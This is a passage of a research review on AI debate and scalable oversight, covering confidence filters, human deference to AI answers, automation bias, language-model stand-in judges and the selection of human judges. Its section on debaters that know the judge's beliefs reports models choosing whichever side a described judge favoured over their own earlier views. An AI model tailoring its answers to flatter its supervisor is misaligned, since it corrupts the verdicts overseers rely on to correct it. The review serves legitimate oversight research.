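A judge's confidence after a debate may be useful even if confidence beforehand makes the judge harder to correct. A supervisor could act only on verdicts that judges are very sure of, and send the remaining questions to other judges or to a longer debate. Carro and colleagues tested this on verdicts from individual judges and from people who had read a debate but had not yet discussed it in a group. Accuracy was 61.3% across all the verdicts, 74.0% for those with a confidence rating of at least 75, and 75.0% for those rated at least 85. The threshold of 85 kept 27.6% of the verdicts.

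These percentages imply that about 60 of roughly 217 verdicts passed the stricter threshold and that 45 of them were right. The rest were right about 56% of the time. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, a gap that large would arise in about one in 100 experiments. The 75% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. Khan's team had more success with a similar filter, perhaps because verified quotations gave their judges better reasons to feel sure.

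Some of the most confident judges may have known the answer before the debate began. Filtering by confidence would then select people with prior knowledge rather than debates that had settled the question. The COVID-19 results suggest that starting confidence would be a poor filter for verdicts after a debate. Keeping only the answers of judges who were strongly confident at the start would have raised accuracy from 63.2% to 69.9% before the debates, but only from 70.1% to 70.7% afterwards, because the less confident judges had become almost as accurate. A supervisor should therefore ask judges for their confidence again after the arguments.

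Filtering verdicts by confidence also works badly when many people share the same mistake. In Carro's debate experiment, judges with the false general belief were much less accurate than the others both before and after the debate. Yet their average confidence was slightly higher, at 61 versus 55 before the debate and 70 versus 66 afterwards. A confidence threshold would probably not have screened them out. On a topic where most people hold the false belief, it could keep mainly wrong verdicts.

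In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were most overconfident when they reported confidence above 80, the range a strict confidence filter would keep. Mainstream judges who started and finished with the wrong answer became about 20 points more confident after a consultancy, compared with 10 after a debate. If developers trained a model only on judges' surest verdicts, they would reward arguments that make people feel certain, including arguments for wrong answers.

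## When the judge's prior belief is that the AI is usually right

A judge with no opinion on a question may still have one about the AI answering it. Someone who knows nothing about contract law might believe, from experience or because a researcher said so, that a certain model gets most such questions right. This belief is also a prior, because it gives the judge a reason to expect the model's answer to be correct before weighing any argument for it. It can lead to deference, which means accepting an answer because the AI gave it, without judging the argument.

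### When deference pays

In ordinary consultancy, a judge gains nothing by deferring to the consultant, because the answer it defends is assigned at random. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the consultant is. If the model gets 75% of two-choice questions right, that judge scores 75% without reading any arguments.

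To do better than the model's 75% accuracy, the judge has to overrule it sometimes and be right in more than half of those cases. If the judge overrules the model on 20 questions out of 100 and is right on 12 of them, the judge corrects 12 mistakes, loses 8 right answers and finishes with 79 correct. If only 8 of the overrulings are right, the judge finishes with 71. Overruling at random would be right only 25% of the time, since that is how often the model is wrong.

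This judge starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the model's answer and needs evidence stronger than 3 to 1 against it to overrule it. A hunch is rarely that strong. If a judge's unaided answers are right 55% of the time, a hunch is evidence of only about 1.2 to 1. If the judge and model also make their mistakes independently, a judge who overruled the model at every disagreement would be right in only 29% of those cases.

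In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed this setup as a baseline that debate protocols should have to beat, because it is simpler than debate. In Roger's version, developers first train the adviser to be as convincing as possible. Most experiments have used an easier version, in which an ordinary model chooses which answer to give.

### A chatbot that was right on three questions in four

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people could improve on such a model. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 (an OpenAI model from 2023), and then gave new probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question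 and could not search the web.

The researchers first asked the model each question directly, then gave each participant four questions, of which the model had answered exactly three correctly. They told participants only that the assistant was right most of the time but not always. They also suggested ways to catch its mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and asking again.

Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% of the time after the conversations. This was a large improvement, but significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer (p = .007).

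The published figures show roughly where they lost ground. Participants gave 768 answers, and the model's direct answer was wrong for 192 of them. They got 72 of those 192 right. To reach 71% overall, they must also have got about 473 of the other 576 right, which means giving up about 103 correct answers. Altogether they departed from the model's answer about 175 times and were right in 41% of those cases, when they needed to be right in more than half. (A few of the 103 may have ended at exactly 50%, which the researchers counted as wrong.)

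In 20 of the 72 successes, participants didn't have to catch a mistake, because the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked. It may also have talked some people out of right answers. In 40 other successes, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies to several questions, or both. Recchia and his co-authors warn that looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

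Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, a setup that resembles a one-round debate. The researchers measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) how far participants moved towards the model's answer. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds.

| | Read both arguments first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds towards the model's answer | 1.07 | 1.60 |
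| Odds multiplied by about | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Someone who starts at 50% and knows only that the model is right three times in four should triple their odds that its answer is correct. The people who read both arguments moved by almost exactly this much, and the others moved further. Reading both arguments also raised accuracy on the questions the model got wrong (p < .001). Kenton and colleagues found a similar result with model judges, who caught more of an adviser's wrong choices when a second model opposed it. But the overall improvement in accuracy was not significant, and the comparison on the model's mistakes alone was not planned.

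People who had read both arguments had worse Brier scores. The scores seem to add the squared errors for the two answers, so always saying 50% would score 0.5 instead of 0.25. On that scale, someone who ignored the arguments and always gave the model's answer a 75% chance would score 0.375, about the same as the people who read both. The others scored better mainly because they were more confident in a model that was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have made their scores worse.

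### Checking the AI's answer online

In their second experiment, Recchia's team gave 106 freelancers in the UK more time, better pay and access to the web. Each freelancer answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to check, which half of the participants received.

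The lists did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not (p = .19). Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Even after doing research, both groups were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. Individual scores also varied little. Among people without the lists, the standard deviation was 4 percentage points, or about two of the 48 questions. If everyone had accepted every answer, they would all have scored exactly 36.

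The researchers also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, with scores from 50% to 90% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Seeing those answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, but ten people are too few to be sure, and they were not assigned to this group at random.

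Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong. Their written explanations, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote in the conference version of the paper, suggest that many became more confident because they found nothing that specifically contradicted the answer. One participant who had struggled with a legal question leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct."

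Some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a clear contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and never for a right one. Someone who starts 75% sure of the AI's answer and finds no contradiction should become 81% sure. But someone who does find one should drop to zero, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%. It actually rose, which fits the researchers' explanation that confirmation bias led people to give too much weight to anything that supported the AI's answer. However, there were only 12 wrong answers, and the online material about some of them may also have been misleading. Comparing how people research those 12 questions with and without seeing the AI's answer would help settle this.

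### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia's team reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

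A person who answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest can be more accurate than either alone, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose the person knows 40 answers out of 100, and the model is right 70% of the time on both those 40 questions and the other 60. Together they get 40 + 42 = 82 right, 12 more than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, the total is 97, a gain of only 2. There is no gain if the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

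On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering incorrectly. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern may suggest that cross-examination wasn't the main reason for the good results, but it doesn't show that questioning the model was useless, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard.

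The researchers found no such pattern on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset, where people had five minutes with a long story and were unlikely to know the answers beforehand. This fits their explanation, but it is still unclear how people outperformed the model there.

### Following wrong advice from AI

Researchers in other fields call a similar tendency automation bias, meaning that people accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation. It also describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust in an AI. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.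 Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people who could decline to answer questions. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the language model in the study nearly always got these wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without AI declined 17% of the questions and were right on 28%. People who could consult the AI declined 1% and were right on 10%. Yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

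Marcoccia and her co-authors acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, but they chose questions on which it wasn't. Unless participants could tell that these questions were unusually hard for the model, they may have been applying a sensible rule to questions chosen to make it fail. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 33% that people with the same incentive achieved without AI.

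Feedback may help people reject an AI's wrong answers more than money does. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. In an experiment with 450 people, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half earned a bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%. The experiment didn't test the bonus and the feedback separately, so the effect of each is unknown, but the feedback would at least have shown people how often the AI was wrong.

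Experiments with newer models suggest that AI help still makes people less likely to correct the AI's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deceptive model outputs and unsafe plans by AI agents. They scored the most common answer among three people for each item. On items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, this answer was right 36.7% of the time when people worked without AI help, but only 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons for each. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on items that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

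Simple deference can't fully explain this result, because people did not know which of the three answers Sonnet preferred. Yet when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and one of the other two was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of tasks and 16% on another. Sonnet may have given more convincing reasons for its preferred answer, or the same features of the question may have misled both people and the model.

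Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar approach with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On the questions the model was least sure about, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The improvement was 17.4 points where the model was right, but a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

People can also defer too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access would have done much better by copying its answers.

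GPT-3.5's judges failed to correct 120 of its 192 wrong answers and abandoned about 103 of its 576 right ones. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably have led them to correct more of its errors but also to abandon more of its right answers. To be more accurate than the model, they needed to get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What a human verdict is worth as models improve

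The experiments by Recchia's team used models from 2023, and current models are right far more often. If people overruled 37.5% of a more accurate model's wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones, as they did with GPT-3.5, the results would be as follows.

| Model's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Change from always deferring | Share of overrulings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | +4 points | 58% |
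| 75% | 71% | −4 points | 41% |
| 90% | 78% | −12 points | 19% |
| 99% | 82% | −17 points | 2% |

At these rates, judges improve on the model only when it is less than about 68% accurate. In practice, they would probably overrule a better model less often, which would limit the loss of accuracy. But they would need stronger evidence to justify overruling it, more than 9 to 1 against a model that is right 90% of the time and more than 99 to 1 against one that is right 99% of the time.

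A judge's doubts can be useful even when the judge shouldn't overrule the model. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the model's direct answers were wrong about 20% of the time when judges ended up agreeing with them and 41% of the time when they didn't. Disagreement was therefore a good reason to check an answer again, and a judge who always defers would never provide it. With a model that is right 99% of the time, only about 2% of the answers the same judges rejected would be wrong, compared with about 0.8% of those they accepted.

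Developers who train a model on judges' verdicts have a further reason to discourage deference. As Roger points out, if the judge always trusts the adviser, every answer earns the maximum reward and training can no longer correct the adviser's mistakes. Roger therefore recommends that the judge rate the argument as if the adviser had been assigned its answer rather than chosen it. The rating would then reflect only the argument's strength, and a supervisor could combine it with the model's track record. If the judge had already considered the track record, the supervisor would count it twice.

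It isn't clear how to get people to judge this way. Shi and Christ's team suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Both of Recchia's experiments did this, and people still moved strongly towards the AI's answer, though most knew little about the subject beforehand. Deference may also increase as answers become more advanced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer when an AI's output is harder to check.

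Zhang and colleagues propose accepting a model's claims based on specific checks instead of how convincing the model seems. For example, an organiser could check a conference schedule by picking one of its requirements at random and comparing it with fixed records. If the schedule has 50 requirements and breaks one of them, each check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the problem, however persuasive the model is. The organiser accepts the schedule only after enough checks have passed. This works only for claims that people can divide into checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and few questions about law or medicine can be divided that way.

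Trust in the AI could affect debates as well. If a judge knows or thinks they can guess which answer the model would give when asked directly, the debater defending that answer starts with an advantage. Recchia et al. call this an implicit consultancy effect. It could matter most when people have to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its goals, because they would already know what it claims and might trust it for being right about so much else. Researchers could test this by showing judges the model's direct answer before a debate and measuring how often they still choose the other side when that answer is wrong.

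## Language models given a belief as stand-ins for human judges

Human judges are slow and expensive to recruit. Rahman and colleagues spent nearly $2,000 on their survey of 650 people before anyone had judged a claim. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people across five experiments, and more than 75,000 from language models. Both teams gave models the kinds of belief that people bring to a debate, then had them judge. If such models responded to arguments as people do, researchers could test a protocol on thousands of simulated judges before paying any human ones. So far, the models have not predicted human judgments well enough for this.

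### Three ways to give a model a belief

Without an assigned belief, a language model usually knows too much to stand in for a non-expert judge. On the ten science topics, the five commercial models that Carro's team tested chose the right answer 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, compared with 48% for people. The models therefore had few wrong answers for a debate to correct.

The simplest way to give a model a belief is to state it in the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before its task. Carro and colleagues told each judge that it had a prior belief about the general topic and should respond "authentically from this perspective". Before the debate, these judges chose the specific answer that fitted their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

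Another method is to describe a whole person to the model. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human participants in age, gender, education, politics, type of residence and beliefs about COVID-19.

The most direct method changes the model's internal activity. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers. Carro's team had three small open models answer 50 science questions while playing a persona, such as a sceptical person with a lifelong fear of flying. They averaged the activations and subtracted the average from when the model answered as itself. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction *v* associated with the persona. While the model judged, the researchers measured how far each activation *h* extended in that direction and raised it to a minimum level *τ* if it fell short:

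new *h* = *h* + *v* × max(*τ* − *h*·*v*, 0).

This method, called persona capping, worked poorly by itself. With personas meant to hold the false belief, Llama and Qwen chose the false answer 34% and 37% of the time, compared with 26% and 32% without any intervention. Gemma chose it 77% of the time, but personas meant to hold the true belief also made Gemma less accurate, so the method may have damaged its knowledge. Combining all three methods produced answers that fitted the intended belief 79% of the time, only slightly more often than the system prompt alone (76%).

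The researchers also had to guess which personas would hold false beliefs. They expected a physicist and an astronomer to hold true beliefs, and a peace activist and several religious characters to hold false ones. A model playing such a character may reproduce a stereotype. In the COVID-19 experiment, real sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges.

### Accurate judges that did not match their human counterparts

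Rahman and colleagues compared the accuracy of several kinds of judge after debates about COVID-19 claims.

| Judge | Right after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona, debaters told the persona | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, debaters not told | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

They conclude that models with human-like personas could help supervise advanced AI. But a faithful imitation of these people would have been right about 70% of the time, and the models scored 8 points higher, which is evidence against using them to predict human judgments. It is also unclear why personas, many of them sceptical of mainstream science, would make GPT-4o more accurate.

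The researchers also checked how often a model reached the same verdict as the person who had judged the same claim.

| Model judge | Agreement in consultancy | Agreement in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 52.2% | 67.9% |
| With a persona | 64.7% | 66.1% |
| With a persona, mainstream judges only | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| With a persona, sceptics only | 62.0% | 64.8% |

The researchers tested these agreement rates against 50%, the rate expected if both judges guessed at random. That standard is too low, because two judges who are usually right will agree more than half the time even if their errors are unrelated. If a persona judge is right 78.5% of the time and a person is independently right 70.1% of the time, both will be right in 55% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so they will agree about 61% of the time. The actual rate in debate was only 5 points higher. For GPT-4o without a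 persona, the same calculation gives 58%, and the actual rate was 10 points higher. The persona seems to have made the model more accurate without making it better at predicting which claims a particular person would get wrong.

In consultancy, the persona did raise agreement, by 12.5 points. But people kept their first answer in 63% of consultancies and 74% of debates, so predicting that nobody would switch would have nearly matched the persona judges in consultancy and beaten them in debate. That prediction requires each person's first answer, which the personas did not include. A fairer benchmark would be how often two people with the same outlook agree after reading the same debate. If they also agree only about 66% of the time, the persona judges predict a person's verdict as well as another person would.

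*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared how models and people judged more than 600 debate speeches and found a similar mismatch. Larger models came close to individual human judgments in some respects, but their overall judging behaviour differed substantially from people's.

### Debate strengthened some assigned beliefs

A model might match people's average accuracy while responding to arguments differently. Carro and colleagues had judges answer both before and after the debate, which makes such differences easier to see. The next table covers judges with a false general belief, which the models received through the system prompt. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

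| Judge with a false belief | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% | 42 of 163 (26%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | 40 of 191 (21%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% | 12 of 186 (6%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13 of 172 (8%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
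| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 6 of 165 (4%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |

After debate, people with a false belief became more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate when given one. When given a true belief, all five models improved, to between 93% and 100% accuracy. Debate therefore moved Claude and GPT-5.2 towards whichever belief the researchers had assigned them. Claude's changes could have been due to chance, but GPT-5.2's were too large for that.

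Claude showed the same pattern in experiments with panels, where each judge answered alone after the debate and before any discussion. In panels of three, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with a true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with a false one. Accuracy moved in these directions in all seven of Carro and colleagues' panel experiments, but only 4 of the 14 changes were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The experiments also reused the same 100 questions, so their results are not fully independent.

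Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were exceptions. Their accuracy, averaged over judges with true and false beliefs, rose by 10 and 7 points respectively, both statistically significant gains. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore too sweeping. A researcher would have found that debate helps mistaken judges if the stand-in was Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that it makes them worse if the stand-in was GPT-5.2.

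All five models, including the exceptions, differed from people in giving up at least two-thirds of the right answers they had started with. Those answers conflicted with the belief in the prompt, so the models may have given them by failing to stick to the assigned role. The rules required each debater to argue from one of the two general beliefs, which would have shown the judge which answer fit its role.

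Another result fits this explanation. The accuracy of Claude judges with a false belief fell from 14.7% to 5.6% when they read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question on another. They had read no arguments about the new question, but the debate had made explicit what their assigned belief implied. People with a false belief became more accurate in the same test.

Using Claude in place of human judges would also have misled researchers about which protocol works better for mistaken judges. People with false beliefs became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy, whereas Claude's results suggest that consultancy corrects mistaken judges better than debate does. After consultancy, Claude's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it was given a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% when it was given a true one.

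The small open models favoured whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Carro's team showed every debate in both orders, which balanced the advantage between the two answers. Using only one order could have made debate seem very helpful or very harmful.

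### Confidence that follows the assigned belief

A model's stated confidence is an even less reliable guide to how people would respond. Carro and colleagues analysed the answers that judges in the panel experiments gave after the debate and before any discussion. Confidence was about 10 points higher when an answer fitted the assigned belief, but only 3.5 points higher when it was correct. Judges with a false belief were therefore usually less confident when they were right. When one right and one wrong answer from these judges were picked at random, the right answer had the higher confidence only 10% to 37% of the time, depending on the experiment.

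Among people, by contrast, the most confident verdicts after a debate were more often correct. A researcher who used these models to design a confidence filter might conclude that it should discard the most confident verdicts. Debate also raised people's average confidence, but it lowered the confidence of all five commercial models when they were assigned a belief, including in groups whose accuracy improved.

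### When debaters know what the judge believes

In both teams' experiments with people, the debaters had no information about the judge's beliefs. An AI system that had talked with its supervisor before might be able to infer them, and Rahman and colleagues cite research in which models persuaded people better when the models had information about those people's backgrounds. Researchers can study this easily with persona judges by showing the persona to the debaters.

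In the COVID-19 debates, having debaters adapt to the judge raised the judges' accuracy from 77.3% to 78.5%. If the models judged about as many debates as people did, the margin of error on this difference is about 5 percentage points, so the result gives little support to Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that debates work better when debaters adapt to the judge. Both debaters also had the same information, so each might have become more persuasive without changing how often the judges were right.

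These debaters had to defend assigned sides, but in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro and colleagues let models choose. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They repeated every question five times and also reworded it. They then discarded the questions on which any model's view changed with the wording, which left 145.

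The researchers then wrote a description of a judge likely to disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to agree with over the one they had favoured earlier. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their earlier view. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < .0001).

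This kind of flattery is more dangerous in consultancy, where no opponent argues against the judge's belief. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often in consultancy than in debate, while the two OpenAI models changed sides more often in debate.

The experiment doesn't show whether models would do the same on factual questions, or when asked to be honest instead of to win. It also doesn't show whether flattery works, because Carro and colleagues instructed Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates, to be objective rather than to play the described character.

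That judge may still have had opinions. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, it decided each question 24 times, with different debaters and the arguments in both orders. On average, it chose its more frequent answer 84.5% of the time, compared with about 58% if it had been choosing at random. Carro and colleagues attribute much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs, although one side may have had better arguments on many questions. Asking the judge for its view before each debate would help to separate these explanations, and researchers should do so even when they have told the model to be neutral.

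### Instructed and held beliefs

A person who thinks that nobody has ever captured an image of a black hole lacks a fact that a debate can supply, but a model told in a prompt to hold this belief has probably already read about the image. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, which would explain why it helped these models less. The models' main difficulty may have been deciding when to stop following the instruction to hold the belief.

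The prompts made that decision harder. They instructed the judge to answer from its assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but also allowed it to change its view if the debate gave "sufficiently strong reasons". Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. Differences between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore reflect how each model resolves conflicting instructions rather than how open it is to argument.

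The prompts also did not specify how strongly the judge should hold the belief, which under the odds rule determines how much evidence it should take to change the verdict. Researchers could state a probability in the prompt and check whether the judge's answers change accordingly. They could also ask about events after the model's training, so that the model lacks the right answer. In experiments with hidden stories, such as those by Khan's team, model judges lacked the relevant facts and did benefit from debate.

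For now, these judges are most useful for finding faults in an experiment before people take part. They can show that the order of arguments matters, or that debaters are breaking the rules. Before using them to estimate how many people would correct a mistake, researchers should check that the models switch answers on the same debates as people do, and that their results predict those of a new human experiment.

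The results are more directly relevant when the actual supervisor is a model. Developers already use models to judge other models' outputs during training, and the instructions for such a judge may contain a mistaken assumption. When GPT-5.2's instructions included a false belief, debate corrected only 6 of its 165 wrong answers.

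## Choosing and training judges

Language models cannot yet replace human judges, so developers who want reliable verdicts must find people who judge well or train people to judge better. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed looking for "superjudges", similar to the superforecasters identified by Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Superforecasters were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals for years, and much of their skill came from methods they improved through practice.

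Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies judges' strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who adjusts when a debater points out the bias could reach unbiased verdicts, but one who welcomes any support for an existing belief would reward debaters for providing it. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They call this an intuition, and warn that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

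### Judges with a good record

The simplest way to choose judges is to keep those who have been right most often. When Michael and colleagues had skilled people debate, average accuracy was 84%, but everyone in the top half of judges was right at least 90% of the time, and two judges were right on all 36 debates they judged between them. Both belonged to the research team, so they knew the protocol unusually well.

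Luck probably helped the two judges with perfect records too. If eight judges each judged 18 debates, with an 84% chance of being right on each, any one judge would have a 4% chance of a perfect record, and at least two of the eight would have one in about one experiment in 20. The chance of two judges named in advance getting all 36 right would be much lower, about one in 530, but nobody named these two in advance.

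Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how much judges differ in skill. It implies that a typical judge was right in 86% of debates between people, a judge one standard deviation better in 90%, and one standard deviation worse in 79%. The standard deviation in skill is therefore about 5 points, compared with about 8 points from chance alone in a score over 18 debates. By these estimates, a judge who got 18 out of 18 debates right should get about 89% of later ones right. Each judge would need to judge about 40 debates for skill to explain as much of the variation in scores as luck does.

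Choosing judges by their record might matter more when they question an AI consultant. In those sessions, estimated accuracy varied far more between judges, from 52% for a judge one standard deviation below average to 97% for a judge one above. However, this estimate comes from only 76 sessions. The consultant was GPT-4, which often revealed when it was defending a wrong answer, so the best judges may have been good at noticing when that particular model was wrong.

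Judges with a good record on one subject may also do less well on other subjects, or on claims they already have firm beliefs about. Irving and Askell list transfer between subjects as an open question, and consider it essential because developers will eventually need judges to decide questions whose answers they can't check independently. Researchers could choose judges by their record on one subject, then test them on another subject about which many of them hold a mistaken belief.

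### Tests of ability

A short test would take less time than building up a long record. Recchia and colleagues gave four reasoning tests to the 192 people who had questioned GPT-3.5. Accuracy on the main task correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at syllogisms. The other two tests, including one with questions that prompt quick wrong answers, showed no clear relationship with accuracy.

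Choosing judges by numeracy would not help much, even if the correlation of 0.25 is taken at face value. People in the top half for numeracy would have scored about 4 points above the overall average of 71%, which is roughly the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer. Numeracy was also no longer a significant predictor once the researchers included other factors. But each person answered only four questions, so the scores were noisy, which would weaken their correlation with any test.

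In the team's second experiment, freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online. Their experience in medicine, law or invented languages did not significantly predict how much probability they gave the right answers. In the first experiment, the researchers told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, and these people were no more accurate than the rest. But the bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 improved by imitating a participant's way of questioning it, so participants could not earn it just by answering correctly.

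### Judges chosen for what they believe

Developers could also choose judges by their beliefs, and questionnaires can predict which way people will lean. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) asked 410 mock jurors about matters such as workplace fairness and corporate responsibility, then had them read a summary of a wrongful-dismissal case and give a verdict. Using only the questionnaires, three professional jury consultants voting together correctly predicted 69% of verdicts in a test group of 137 jurors. A statistical model trained on the other jurors correctly predicted 82%. The published figures imply that always guessing the more common verdict would have been correct for about 57%.

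The researchers left out jurors who sided with neither party, which probably made prediction easier. The case also had no known right answer, so the experiment can't show whether removing jurors with strong leanings would make verdicts more accurate.

Suppose every debate favours one answer by 3 to 1, and the favoured answer is correct in three debates out of four. Under the odds rule, judges with no opinion choose the favoured answer, so they are right 75% of the time. Judges who are 90% sure of an answer start with odds of 9 to 1, so a single debate never changes their verdict.

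| Judges chosen | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 50% (guessing) | 75% |
| 90% sure of the right answer | 100% | 100% |
| 90% sure of the wrong answer | 0% | 0% |
| Half of each confident group | 50% | 50% |

Judges who start out sure of the right answer score highest, but the debate contributes nothing to their score. A developer would have to know the answer already to select them, and so wouldn't need judges.

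Screening judges for a correct general belief has a similar problem. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, 70% of judges with the true general belief finished with the right answer, compared with 58% of all judges. Keeping only the first group would have raised accuracy to 70% without improving anyone's judgment. It would also have required knowing which general belief was true, and a developer who knew that could simply tell every judge. If the developer were mistaken, screening would remove the judges best placed to notice the mistake.

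Another option is to choose judges who doubt a claim, on the theory that only good evidence will convince them. But in the COVID-19 debates, strongly confident judges changed their answer 44 times, and only 23 of those changes were to the right answer. Judges who doubt a claim will also tend to reject it when it is true but supported by only moderately strong evidence.

Developers could also recruit equal numbers of judges with opposing beliefs, much as Carro and colleagues did, without needing to know which belief is right. But as the table shows, balance alone doesn't make any individual judge's verdict more accurate.

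Neutral judges have the clearest advantage in this example, and developers can look for them without knowing which answer is correct. But people with no opinion on vaccines or climate change may be hard to find, and may have paid little attention to these subjects. They also depend entirely on what the debaters tell them.

### Experience and awareness of manipulation

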